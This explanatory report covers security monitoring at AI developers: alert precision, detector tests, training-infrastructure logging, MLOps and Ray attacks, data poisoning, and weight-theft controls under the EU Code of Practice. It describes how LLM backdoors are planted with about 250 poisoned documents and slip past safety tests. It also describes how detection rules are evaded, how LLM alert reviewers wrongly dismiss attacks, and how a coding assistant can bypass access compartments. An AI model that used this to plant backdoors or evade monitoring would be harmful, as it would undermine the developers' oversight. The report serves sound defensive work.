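Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions a day, a session being one continuous period of activity by a user or program, and 100 of them are malicious. Even a detector that flags 99% of the malicious sessions and only 0.1% of the harmless ones produces 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones every day, so only about 1% of the alerts are correct.

To get the general formula, let b be the base rate (the malicious share of all sessions), d the detection rate (the share of malicious sessions that the detector flags, which researchers call recall) and f the false-positive rate. Out of N sessions, Nb are malicious and the detector flags dNb of them. The other N(1 − b) are harmless and it flags fN(1 − b) of those. Precision is the true alerts divided by all alerts, and N cancels:

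precision = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an attack given an alert. In the example, b is 1 in 100,000, and the table shows how that probability varies with the detector.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
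| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 70 | 100 | 41% |

Catching the last 1% of attacks barely changes the precision. To make half the alerts correct, the provider has to cut the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000.

Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) and reached a similar figure. He imagined a small network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. In the published tests he compared this with, the anomaly detectors' false-positive rates were at least ten times too high, while the best signature-based detector, which matched known attack patterns, came close. He acknowledged that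 his inputs were assumptions. He also thought operators would stop trusting a system that was wrong half the time, though he had to rely on studies of places like power stations and paper mills for this.

*CORTEX* (2025) cites industry reports in which 40 to 45% of alerts are false and an academic study in which the share approaches 99%. Security writers often call this share the "false-positive rate", but in statistics that term means the share of harmless events that are wrongly flagged. The share of alerts that are false is one minus the precision, and it can reach 99% when attacks are rare, even if a detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless sessions.

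The absence of an alert is also almost always correct, but this doesn't show that the detector works. A detector that never fired would be correct for 99.999% of the sessions in the example.

Theft of weights is far rarer than 100 cases a day. If a provider logs a million checkpoint reads a day and suffers one theft a year, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 gives ten false alerts a day, or 3,650 for each real theft. A small team could check ten alerts a day, and the harm from a theft may well justify the effort. But after 3,000 false alarms of the same kind, the team may check the next alert less carefully.

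The number of false alerts depends heavily on what counts as one event. If the software groups every 400 reads into one session, it evaluates 2,500 sessions a day instead of a million reads. The same false-positive rate then produces one false alert every 40 days, if the detector can achieve that rate on sessions.

### Combining signals

Requiring several signals before raising an alert can greatly increase precision. Before any signal, the odds that a session in the example is malicious are about 1 to 100,000. Each signal multiplies the odds by d/f, so a mediocre detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate multiplies them by 90. One such signal gives a precision of 0.09%, two give 7.5% and three give 88%. However, requiring all three lowers the detection rate to 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

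This multiplication assumes that the detectors' false alerts are independent, but in practice one false alert often makes another more likely. A researcher who travels to a conference may log in from a new country, on a new laptop and at an unusual hour, which sets off three detectors for the same harmless reason. Suppose the second detector fires on 30%, instead of 1%, of the harmless sessions that the first has already flagged. It then multiplies the odds by only 3, and the precision after two signals is 0.27% instead of 7.5%.

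Canale's software keeps a running risk r for every person, machine and job. A new signal with weight w changes it to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), so two signals of weight 0.5 raise the risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, which is above the alert threshold of 0.7. This formula also treats the signals as independent. In the tests, reducing the weight of rules that fire often helped most. The reduced weight is w = s/(1 + n/10), where s is the signal's own score and n is how many times a day its rule fires. With a score of 0.8, a rule that fires once a day gets a weight of 0.73, and one that fires 90 times gets 0.08. This weighting produced 30 false alerts a day, compared with 290 under a milder reduction, and detected just as many attacks.

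The risk score halves every six hours because a longer half-life produces more false alerts. Lengthening the half-life from one hour to 24 raised false alerts from 9.7 to 120 a day. But a short half-life helps a thief who copies a few files each night, since each night's signal shrinks to a sixteenth of its weight by the next night.

Canale also let the software pass some of the risk between linked entities, such as a person, their laptop and the job they started. With false alerts limited to ten a day, this raised the detection rate from 62% to 81% for attacks that left traces in several layers of the system, but only from 63% to 66% for attacks confined to one layer.

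### What recent tests measured

The limit of ten false alerts a day represents what analysts can realistically read. The next table shows how much Canale's ranking of detectors depends on this limit. "Tuned" means the software learned exceptions for accounts and machines that regularly trigger a rule for harmless reasons.

| Method | False alerts a day | Attacks found | Attacks found within 10 false alerts a day |
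|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Isolation Forest (flags unusual hourly activity) | 270 | 36% | 3% |
| Sequence model (flags unusual orders of events) | 14,000 | 58% | 4% |
| Tuned correlation rules | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Combined signals, weighted by rarity | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Combined signals, tuned and passed between linked entities | 19 | 71% | 71% |

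Signatures find the most attacks, but they are unusable on their own because they produce 4,640 false alerts a day, more than anyone can read. The log anomaly detectors do little better within the limit.

These figures come from a preprint by a single author, Canale, who designed the simulated company, its attacks and the pipeline under test. The results are best cases for two reasons. Every system in the simulation keeps good logs, and detection rates fell on ten attack types that Canale wrote after tuning the rules. The rate dropped from 85% to 22% for the tuned rules and from 97% to 30% for the best combined method.

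Canale studied insider threats using CERT r4.2, a popular dataset of fictional employees, some of whom steal data. Behaviour baselines found 89% of the cases but raised 291 false alerts a day. Combining the signals cut false alerts to between 1.5 and 5.4 a day, but also cut the share of cases found to about 46%.

Real logs gave worse results. Los Alamos National Laboratory has published about a billion login records covering 58 days. They include the activity of a red team, a group hired to attack the organisation as a test. On this data, the detectors for new combinations of user and machine fired 32,000 times a day. When limited to 100 false alerts a day, Canale's pipelines raised only one alert that caught red-team activity, and its evidence covered 19 of the 169 cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pipelines, because they had only one log source and nothing to correlate it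 with.

### Language models as alert reviewers

Adding a language model as the last stage of the simulated pipeline cut false alerts from 32.7 a day to about 3. Depending on the model, it also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected. Canale got better results by limiting in advance which alerts the model could close. High-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and the model (Gemini 4) reviewed the rest. This pipeline found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alerts a day. The model dismissed none of the 25 detected attacks that depended on its decision, but it dismissed four in three new simulated worlds.

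Tsegai and colleagues had GPT-4.1, a language model from April 2025, investigate alerts by searching the logs itself. They used 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, of which 225 belonged to the attack. They tried five common methods of organising the model's work, and the best still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. One recurring error was treating an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. With one method, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, and 30.3% when at least one did.

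Their results also show that correlated errors limit the benefit of combining methods. If the five methods had erred independently, about nine attack alerts would have been missed by all five, but the actual number was 26. An analyst who read every alert escalated by at least one method would have seen 199 attack alerts and 143 harmless ones, while one who read only the alerts escalated by all five would have seen 32 attack alerts and no harmless ones.

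Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent investigates an alert and proposes a verdict, another challenges the verdict, and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. This is a large improvement, but the debate between agents may not be the main reason for it. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone caught as many attacks as the full system, although it raised more false alarms.

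The test was also easier than it looks, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two web-server rules that never fired on harmless activity in the sample. Someone who knew this could have caught more attacks than the new system, with no false alarms, by escalating every alert from those two rules. The system missed all three alerts from another kind of scanning. It also missed one of the two alerts in which an attacker gained extra privileges, which is closer to what someone stealing model weights would do.

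*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports much higher scores for newer models on smaller sets of alerts. GPT-5 classified 34 of 35 alerts correctly, but its one error was missing one of only five attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96% on 100 alerts, half of them attacks, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 50 harmless ones. At the same error rates, if only one alert in 1,000 were an attack, about 1% of the alerts it escalated would be attacks.

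### Why a research cluster is harder

Many detectors rely on spotting new behavior, which is routine in a research cluster, where researchers write new programs every day, run them once and start jobs at odd hours. Canale measured how this affects one signal, the first appearance of a program. When the simulated company installed 300 new harmless programs a day, the combined method's detection rate for attacks using new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%, because it had learned to give little weight to a signal that fired constantly.

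Milder changes (a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday) raised false alerts only from 30 to 35 a day. A provider can also look for events that stay meaningful when behaviour varies, such as a checkpoint read with no associated job.

Detection is also harder at larger scale. With ten times as many people and ten times the traffic, one of the stronger combined methods found 32% of attacks with at most ten false alerts a day, down from 62%. The computation needed per event hardly changed, but there was ten times as much harmless activity that could be ranked above an attack, while the limit on false alerts stayed the same.

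### Coverage, speed and rehearsed attacks

Detection coverage is the share of relevant attack methods for which a provider has both the necessary records and a detector that works on them. A high overall detection rate can hide a gap in coverage. In Canale's tests, every method that stayed within the alert limit missed bulk copying that showed up in only one log, and weight theft might look much like this. Adding baselines for each account, table and hour of day caught 29 of 39 cases of such copying without adding false alerts. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alerts on nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 spikes in data replication.

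Time to detect runs from the attacker's first action to the alert, and time to contain runs until the attacker can do no more harm. Teams can calculate these times only for attacks they found, so a team with a good average may still have missed some thefts. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes, stopped 17 attacks and required 6 human reviews a day. Having a person review every alert took 28.7 minutes, stopped 32 attacks and required 76 reviews a day. Copying a two-terabyte checkpoint at ten gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes. If both containment times are measured from the start of copying, human review would contain the theft just after the last file was copied, and automatic containment would do so after about a third of the files. However, 2 of the automatic system's 16 actions a day hit harmless activity, and in a training cluster such a mistake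 could halt an expensive run.

Analysts see plenty of false alerts in everyday work, so providers can estimate their false-positive rate from it, but not their detection rate. If no alert for weight theft has ever fired, perhaps nobody has tried it or the detector stopped working when someone renamed a log field. Staff therefore have to rehearse attacks, for example by copying a dummy checkpoint with a test account and recording whether and how quickly an alert appears. Megas and colleagues advise feeding AI red-team reports into detection pipelines.

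Catching a few rehearsed attacks is weak evidence that a detector rarely misses. If it catches 20 out of 20 independent rehearsals, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it misses less than 1% would take about 300 rehearsals without a miss. Rehearsals also cover only the attacks that someone thought to include. The complete pipeline with Gemini 4 caught 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used for tuning, but only 17% of attacks of other types.

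### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Developers of the most advanced models can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 4.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to installing endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, intrusion detection systems (IDS) or both "on all networks and devices". EDR software monitors individual machines for suspicious programs and behaviour, while an IDS typically monitors network traffic. Signatories must also have a security team that monitors EDR alerts and handles incidents "in a timely and effective manner". This leaves a small gap, because a company may install only an IDS, and the clause about the team doesn't mention IDS alerts.

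The same appendix provides for frequent red-teaming, as appropriate to the risk, and periodic integrity tests of staff, so signatories have to check some of their defences. It sets no figures for false alerts, coverage or speed of detection. EDR and IDS tools do not normally include the job scheduler's records, so a provider could install both everywhere and staff the team around the clock but still get no alert about the 03:00 reads.

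## Events in training infrastructure

Many of the most useful records about training come from the job scheduler, the code repository and similar systems. An attacker with access to these systems can change a model or learn how the provider makes it, often without installing anything that EDR software would flag as malicious.

### What to record in each part

The table divides the training environment into seven parts. An experiment tracker is a database of the settings and results of training runs. A secrets store issues passwords, keys and tokens to the people and programs that need them. A notebook is an interactive document in which researchers write and run code.

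| Part | Events to record | Pattern that should raise an alert | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stores | Reads, writes, deletions and approvals; the dataset's hash at each stage | The hash changes between approval and use | Someone fixed a formatting error and did not ask for a new approval |
| Code repositories | Commits (saved changes), reviews, downloads, new access tokens | Running code matches no reviewed commit; an account downloads many other teams' repositories | Quick debugging; a new employee setting up a laptop |
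| Package sources | Each package installed, with its version, hash and origin | An unapproved version, or one with no matching release in the project's own repository | An automatic update |
| Job scheduler | Submissions, cancellations, the account behind each, the machines used | A job starts outside the scheduler or has no known owner; one account cancels other people's jobs | An engineer testing a repaired machine |
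| Accelerator cluster | Processor use, memory, power draw, running programs, hardware errors, outbound connections | A supposedly idle machine draws full power; a machine contacts an unfamiliar address | A faulty sensor; a new data supplier |
| Experiment tracker | Views, exports, edits and deletions | An account exports runs from projects it does not work on; results change after a run has ended | A researcher comparing methods across teams |
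| Secrets store | Each request, who or what made it, and whether it succeeded | A notebook reads another team's credentials | Two teams sharing a project |

Detecting most of these patterns requires correlating records from two systems, which is easier if the provider creates a manifest for each job at submission. The manifest lists the submitter, the commit, the dataset hash, the package versions and the credentials the job may request. When the job starts, a program checks what each machine has loaded against the manifest. This catches altered datasets, code edited on the machine, and swapped packages. The program has to run outside the job's control, because malicious code in the job could otherwise report the expected hashes.

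The check misses problems already present when the job was submitted, such as a malicious commit that a colleague approved. It would also be tiresome for small experiments, where researchers may edit and rerun code every few minutes. A provider would probably block mismatches only on large runs and record them on other runs.

### IBM's attacks on training platforms

IBM's X-Force Red, a team that companies hire to test their security by attacking them, has published two studies of platforms for building and running models. One of them, *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* by Hawkins and Thompson, covers Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, Google's Vertex AI and a smaller platform called BigML. Hawkins and Thompson used stolen credentials to copy models from the first two and private datasets from BigML. They also noted a lack of public rules for detecting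 such misuse.

Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* extended the work to Amazon SageMaker and to MLflow, an open-source experiment tracker and model registry. The attacks in the paper all began with a stolen credential, and Hawkins's team had already used them in tests for clients. In one, a notebook contained the MLflow password in plain text, which gave the team access to the stored models. In another, a token left on a shared drive let the team change training code, which the platform then automatically fetched and ran. The team also gained full administrator rights on a SageMaker machine by changing a notebook's startup script, and replaced stored models with files that run code when loaded.

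Copying models from SageMaker required only read permissions, so a provider that restricts write access but grants read access widely is still exposed to model theft.

The next table lists the log entries these attacks left and the detections Hawkins proposes. In Amazon's logs, GetObject means reading a file and PutObject means writing one. Azure calls the same operations GetBlob and PutBlob.

| Activity | Log entries | Proposed detection |
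|---|---|---|
| Copying a model (SageMaker) | ListModels, DescribeModel, GetBucketVersioning, GetObject | All four from one identity and network address within 24 hours |
| Replacing a model (SageMaker) | The same four and PutObject | All five from one identity and address within 24 hours |
| Changing a notebook's startup script (SageMaker) | Listing, updating, stopping and starting notebooks; creating a startup configuration | All five from one identity and address within 24 hours |
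| Replacing a model (Azure) | GetBlob, PutBlob, reads of the model and data store entries | Join the storage and machine-learning logs by subscription and resource group |
| Copying a model (MLflow) | Searches of model versions, file downloads | Search the server's access log for these requests |

The SageMaker rules detect sequences of actions that may indicate an intruder exploring the system, such as listing all the models, looking up the details of one and then downloading it. The theft rule will not fire if an employee who already knows where the file is skips the listing, or if the thief spreads the steps over two days or switches IP address halfway through. A data scientist legitimately updating a model may also produce the whole sequence. Hawkins shows that the rules caught the team's own attacks but gives no false-alert rates for normal work.

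The rules also depend on logging that may be switched off. MLflow needs extra startup options before it keeps a suitable access log, and the SageMaker theft rule cannot fire if the provider doesn't record individual file reads. One of the proposed MLflow searches looks for the name of IBM's own attack tool, so it detects only intruders who use that tool without changing the name.

### Exposed Ray clusters

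Criminals have attacked training infrastructure too. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads a computation across many machines. By design, anyone who can reach its job interface can submit a job without a password. Ray's maintainers dispute that this is a vulnerability and say Ray belongs inside a trusted network. In March 2024 the security company Oligo revealed that attackers had been exploiting the job interface on clusters exposed to the internet, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The attackers mined cryptocurrency, stole passwords and keys, and took data from AI workloads.

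*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers, which Oligo discovered in early November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. These attackers also submitted their code as ordinary Ray jobs, so a rule that flags programs running outside the scheduler would have missed their first step. Ray's job history showed the jobs' commands and error messages, and the attackers used the error messages to correct their code. To detect such jobs, a provider needs to know who submitted each one, but Ray could not identify the submitters because it did not require a login.

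The attackers tried to hide the mining by limiting it to about 60% of a machine's processors and giving their programs the names of normal Linux components. On one cluster, the mining program occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use. Comparing the dashboard with the GPU driver's figures or the server's power draw could have exposed the difference.

Infected machines also downloaded a script every 15 minutes. Such regular traffic is usually easy to find in egress records, but the script came from GitLab and later GitHub, code-hosting sites that research machines contact routinely. Removing the attackers' accounts did not stop them for long. GitLab removed their account on 5 November, and they were using GitHub by 10 November. When GitHub removed that account a week later, they opened another within two hours.

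Attackers who mine cryptocurrency on a company's servers waste its computing time, and their access can also expose its most valuable files. One compromised server was connected to storage that held 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers took database passwords and could have taken models.

Oligo, which sells software for detecting such attacks, counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet. The count includes some decoys set up by researchers, and only a portion of the servers were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised. A leading provider is unlikely to expose its main training cluster this way, but a researcher might well expose a temporary cluster in a rented cloud account.

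### Compromised packages

Attackers can also get malicious code into a training environment by putting it in a package that the provider's staff install. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source library for calling models from different companies. The code searched the machine for passwords and cloud keys and sent them to a domain that resembled the project's. One version added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the code could run even if no program used the library.

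A mistake in the malicious code helped expose it by making the code launch copies of itself until a developer's machine ran out of memory. The package index removed both malicious versions within hours. The attack also left less obvious signs. The malicious versions had no matching release in the project's code repository, and infected machines gained a new startup file and contacted an unfamiliar domain.

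Checking where a package came from does not always reveal tampering. In December 2024, attackers got into the automated build process of Ultralytics, a computer-vision library, and the project's official build system published packages containing a cryptocurrency miner. Because these packages had genuine proof of origin, a provider would have had to compare their contents with the source code or notice the unexplained processor use to find the miner.

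The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated attacks through software suppliers as feasible even for amateurs. For level 3 and above, the recommended measures include reviewing every outside package and pinning it to a vetted version. Pinning makes monitoring much easier, because any installation that isn't on the vetted list becomes an event worth checking. The drawback is that security fixes also have to wait for review.

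### Tampered training data

Staff legitimately change training data many times as they remove duplicates, filter out poor text and convert the rest into tokens, so a single dataset hash is not enough. For each step, the provider has to record the version of the processing code and the hashes of the input and output. Staff can then rerun a step on a random portion of the data and check that they get the same result. If someone has edited that portion of the output by hand, the results will differ.

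Login monitoring and hash checks don't help if a document was malicious when the provider downloaded it. The attacker may have edited a public web page months earlier without touching the provider's systems, so the logins are legitimate and the hashes match.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how few poisoned documents an attacker needs to implant a backdoor in a language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents added to the training data. Each document contained some normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave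 normally otherwise.

The poisoning attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

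An alarm based on volume would almost certainly miss a change this small. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean documents were about as long, the largest training set would contain roughly 155 million documents. An alarm set to fire when 0.1% of them look suspicious would require about 155,000 suspicious documents, roughly 620 times as many as the attacker used.

Random inspection has a similar problem, because the inspection work grows with the dataset while the attacker's work stays about the same. For a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document, staff would have to sample about 86,000 documents from the smallest model's standard training set and 1.9 million from the largest's. They would then have to recognise the poisoned document.

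A filter could find the gibberish in this experiment fairly easily. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure its effect without further training. They also tested a subtler backdoor that switches the model's answers from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened this backdoor, and how quickly depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. Their largest model was small by current standards, so the results don't show that 250 documents would be enough for a frontier model or a more complicated backdoor.

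Providers can look for poisoning in smaller groups of data. If one supplier delivers 1,000 documents and 250 contain the same odd phrase, the pattern is obvious within that delivery but easy to miss in the full dataset. Software can also search for rare phrases that recur in unrelated documents, although copyright notices and website menus will cause many false alerts.

This kind of tracking should work best for fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model responds to requests. Fine-tuning datasets are smaller, and the provider can record which contractor wrote each example. Tracking is needed there because, as Souly and colleagues also showed, poisoned fine-tuning examples can make models comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. Their models still refused without the trigger, so ordinary safety tests could easily have missed the backdoor.

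The EU Code of Practice lists checking training data for signs of tampering as one of its measures against insider threats. Signatories may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective. The Code doesn't specify how to do the check or how small a change it should detect. A provider that only compares hashes before training could reasonably claim to check for tampering, but it would find none of the poisoned documents in this experiment.

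### Sabotage, hardware faults and bugs

The best-known allegation of sabotage during training concerns ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company accuses a doctoral intern surnamed Tian of tampering with a research project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August, confirmed the case publicly in October and sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach* (2024) cites a Chinese report that ByteDance accused him in an internal memo of manipulating code and making unauthorised changes.

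People Matters gives the most detailed list of alleged traces: random delays in training, terminated sessions, reversed training steps, altered weights in colleagues' models and a backdoor in checkpoint files. Tian also allegedly attended meetings where colleagues tried to find the cause, and used what he learned to refine the sabotage. ByteDance reportedly discovered his actions when it reviewed the disruptions. These are claims by one side in a lawsuit, and Tian repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the investigation. The cost is also disputed. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) put the damage at $10 million in its headline, but ByteDance rejected rumours of losses in the millions and said its official projects were unaffected.

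Most of the alleged actions would look like everyday problems on a training cluster. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, roughly one every three hours. It attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Some faulty chips produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, which can look like deliberate tampering with the weights.

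Investigators can separate the explanations by changing one condition at a time and looking at what the failures have in common.

| Check | Hardware fault | Ordinary bug | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same steps on other machines | The problem usually disappears | It usually recurs | It recurs if the cause is in the code or data, and disappears if someone intervened by hand |
| Compare the running code and data with the job's manifest | They match | They usually match | They may differ |
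| Find what the failed jobs share | A machine, rack or network cable | A version of the code | Often a team or an owner |
| See which accounts acted just before each failure | No consistent pattern | The author of a recent change | The same account, often with no role in the job |

To repeat the steps, investigators need a checkpoint from before the failure, the same data in the same order, and the same random settings. Even then, large training runs often give slightly different numbers each time, so investigators have to know how much variation is normal.

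Failure counts can show where to look, but not why the jobs failed. Suppose 10% of jobs fail across the cluster, and 8 of one researcher's 20 jobs fail in a week. If failures were independent, the probability of 8 or more would be about 1 in 2,400. If 500 researchers each ran 20 jobs a week, this would still happen by chance about 11 times a year. Bugs in the researcher's own code are also a much more common cause of failures than sabotage by a colleague.

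Records of who did what are more useful. If a person ended the sessions, the scheduler should have logged the cancellation and the account that made it. If someone altered a colleague's weights, the storage service should have logged a write and the file's hash should have changed. Given the allegation about the meetings, investigators should also keep these records away from the team until they have ruled out its members.

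### Theft of know-how

An intruder in the training environment may want the provider's methods more than its files. These methods are spread across code, design documents and the experiment tracker, which can be especially revealing because it also shows which ideas failed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noted in a July 2026 report that improved methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method can therefore help a rival with several generations of models, if the rival has the chips and engineers to use it.

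Alarms based on file size don't help protect methods, which take up very little space, so monitoring has to focus on who opens which documents and where copies go. The table shows what each of RAND's levels for protecting insights adds.

| Insight level | Monitoring it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | EDR on important devices; intrusion detection on networks |
| 2 | A service that blocks connections to known malicious domains |
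| 3 | Software that looks for sensitive data leaving the company; comparison of each user with past behaviour; tracking of transfers between compartments; spot checks of desks and devices |
| 4 | Traceable variants of documents; tracking of every copy made from a sensitive file; searches for hidden radios and unauthorised devices; combined review of building entries, travel and communications |
| 5 | No new detection tools; isolated facilities, vetted staff and limits on travel |

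A compartment is a set of documents and systems that only named people may access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend an alert when someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments to the same place. Such copying is a good signal because few people need to assemble the complete method. The alert works only if the provider has already divided its research into compartments, which many researchers would resist because they need to combine ideas from different teams.

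The traceable variants at level 4 are versions of a document with small deliberate differences, such as one changed setting in a training recipe. If a variant turns up outside the company, the difference shows which person or group received it. But this reveals a theft only after the fact, and only if the provider sees the stolen copy. Changed settings could also spoil an honest colleague's experiment, so the provider has to choose details that don't affect the results.

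An AI coding assistant with access to the entire codebase can bypass compartments by suggesting one team's method to an employee who isn't allowed to open that team's repository. The provider can prevent this by limiting each of the assistant's searches to files the employee is allowed to open. The provider's logs should name the employee as well as the assistant.

The 20 experts in RAND's study consistently named human contact, including careless conversations and conference talks, as their top concern. They also warned that former employees may not realise that something they remember is a trade secret. A provider can use download logs to check which documents a departing researcher downloaded in the last month, but not to find out what the researcher had already learned.

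## Events around stored model weights

Weights are easier to monitor than know-how, because every copy has to sit on a machine that can keep records.

### From storage to memory

Suppose a provider has trained a model with a trillion weights and stores each weight in one byte, so the weights take up one terabyte. A copy may be in storage, in transit between machines, or in the memory of a server that runs the model. The table lists the main events. An unmanaged device is one that the provider does not administer, such as an employee's own laptop.

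| State of the weights | Event | Source of the record | When it looks suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | A person or job creates a copy | Storage service | The provider's register of copies has no matching entry |
| At rest | An administrator changes who may read the files | Access management system | Nobody requested the change, or someone reverses it an hour later |
| At rest | An account reads all the files (a bulk read) | Storage service | No job or server start requires it |
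| In transit | A machine sends the files to an unmanaged device | Storage service, endpoint software | Always |
| Arriving at a server | The key service releases a decryption key | Key service | There are more releases than server starts |
| Arriving at a server | The server fails hardware attestation, a check of its firmware and software | Key service | No recent update explains the failure |
| In memory | A program writes the contents of memory to disk | Operating system | Always, if the memory holds decrypted weights |
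| Any | Someone enters the data centre | Door system, guards | There is no work order, or a drive is missing afterwards |

Many stray copies are accidents, left behind by backups, caches and abandoned tests. A provider can look for them by scanning its storage for files whose hashes match those of the registered weights. The scan misses converted copies. If an engineer reduces each weight from eight bits to four, the new files are half the size and have different hashes, but they still contain a usable model. Conversion jobs therefore have to register their output as a new copy.

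A permission change is easy to overlook because no data moves. An intruder might grant an account access, copy the files and then remove the access. A weekly snapshot of permissions would show nothing unusual, so the log has to contain every change.

If a provider encrypts its stored weights, each server has to obtain a key before it can load them. These key releases are unusually useful events to monitor because there are so few of them. Loading 400 files produces 400 read records but perhaps only one key release. A provider that starts 50 servers a day should see about 50 releases, few enough for an analyst to account for each one. However, each server keeps its key in memory, so an intruder who takes over a running server does not trigger another release.

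Some providers release the decryption key only after attestation. The server's hardware signs a fingerprint of the firmware and software it has loaded, and the key service compares this with a list of approved fingerprints. Most failures will follow routine updates that someone forgot to add to the list. An attacker who can edit the list is more dangerous because they can make a tampered server pass, so changes to the list deserve at least as much attention as failed checks.

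When a server crashes, it may save its memory to disk to help engineers find the fault. If the server was running the model, this leaves an unintended, unencrypted copy of the weights on disk. Providers can turn off these crash files on such servers and treat any new one as a security event.

A drive that holds the whole model fits in a pocket, so a thief can take the weights without leaving a trace in the network records. Technicians in a large data centre often replace failed drives, so the provider has to compare door records with work orders, and the serial numbers of removed drives with the records of their destruction. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless unless the thief also gets the key.

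### The EU Code as a list of monitoring tasks

Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 of the European Commission's Code of Practice cover "unreleased model parameters". Most of their measures are preventive, but each implies something to monitor. The next table lists the measures beside their closest equivalents in RAND's benchmarks.

| Measure in the Code | Monitoring task | Closest RAND measures |
|---|---|---|
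| Secure registry of all devices and locations that store weights (4.2) | Compare the registry with what is actually in storage | SL2: block stray copies or search for them regularly. SL3: a few central stores; several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy |
| Alerts on copying to unmanaged devices (4.2) | Check every destination against the device inventory | SL2: weights on servers only, never on laptops. SL3: no direct read access, even for authorised users |
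| Encryption in storage and transport, with keys in a security chip; decryption only into temporary memory (4.2) | Log key releases; look for decrypted files on disk | SL2: keys in a key management system. SL4: keys that never leave the protected hardware |
| Confidential computing, as appropriate (4.2) | Record attestation results | SL4: the same, with protection against physical attack |
| Restricted entry and regular inspections of data centres (4.2) | Compare door records with work orders | SL3: sweeps for intruders (e.g. hourly) and for devices (e.g. monthly). SL4: no one or two people can get in without further approval |
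| Authorisation of necessary people and software only, checked at least every six months (4.3) | Compare each permission with current duties and recent use | SL3: permissions expire unless renewed; staff with access undergo screening every six months |
| Output rate limiting (4.3) | Add up the data leaving through every interface | SL3: limits on researchers' own code. SL4: limits on all connections, enforced in hardware |
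| Few people with access through less protected interfaces (4.3) | Count them and report any increase | SL3: 100 people with output-limited access, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, 20 able to make copies |

Most of the Code's measures correspond to SL2 or SL3, with confidential computing as the main exception. The Code mostly omits the numbers needed to judge how well a measure works, such as how soon a new copy must appear in the registry or how low an output limit must be. Two signatories could therefore both comply and have very different levels of protection.

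The six-month review sets a specific interval, but a long one. A researcher who moves to another team just after a review could keep access to the weights for half a year. RAND's expiring permissions are safer because a forgotten account loses its access. The Code's review also covers software, which matters because people can easily miss when a program no longer needs its permissions.

In RAND's benchmarks, the method of looking for suspicious activity also changes with the security level. At SL2 the provider records every sensitive interaction in an append-only log. At SL3 staff read a sample of the traffic to and from the weights, while software checks for sudden increases in volume, unusually long connections and large outputs that aren't readable text. At SL4 every communication must fit one of a small number of understood patterns, and anything else raises an alert. This is more practical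 for an isolated weight store, which may have only a few legitimate uses, than for a research network, where new behaviour is normal and the approach would not work. RAND accepts that the SL4 approach may not be feasible for all of an organisation's systems.

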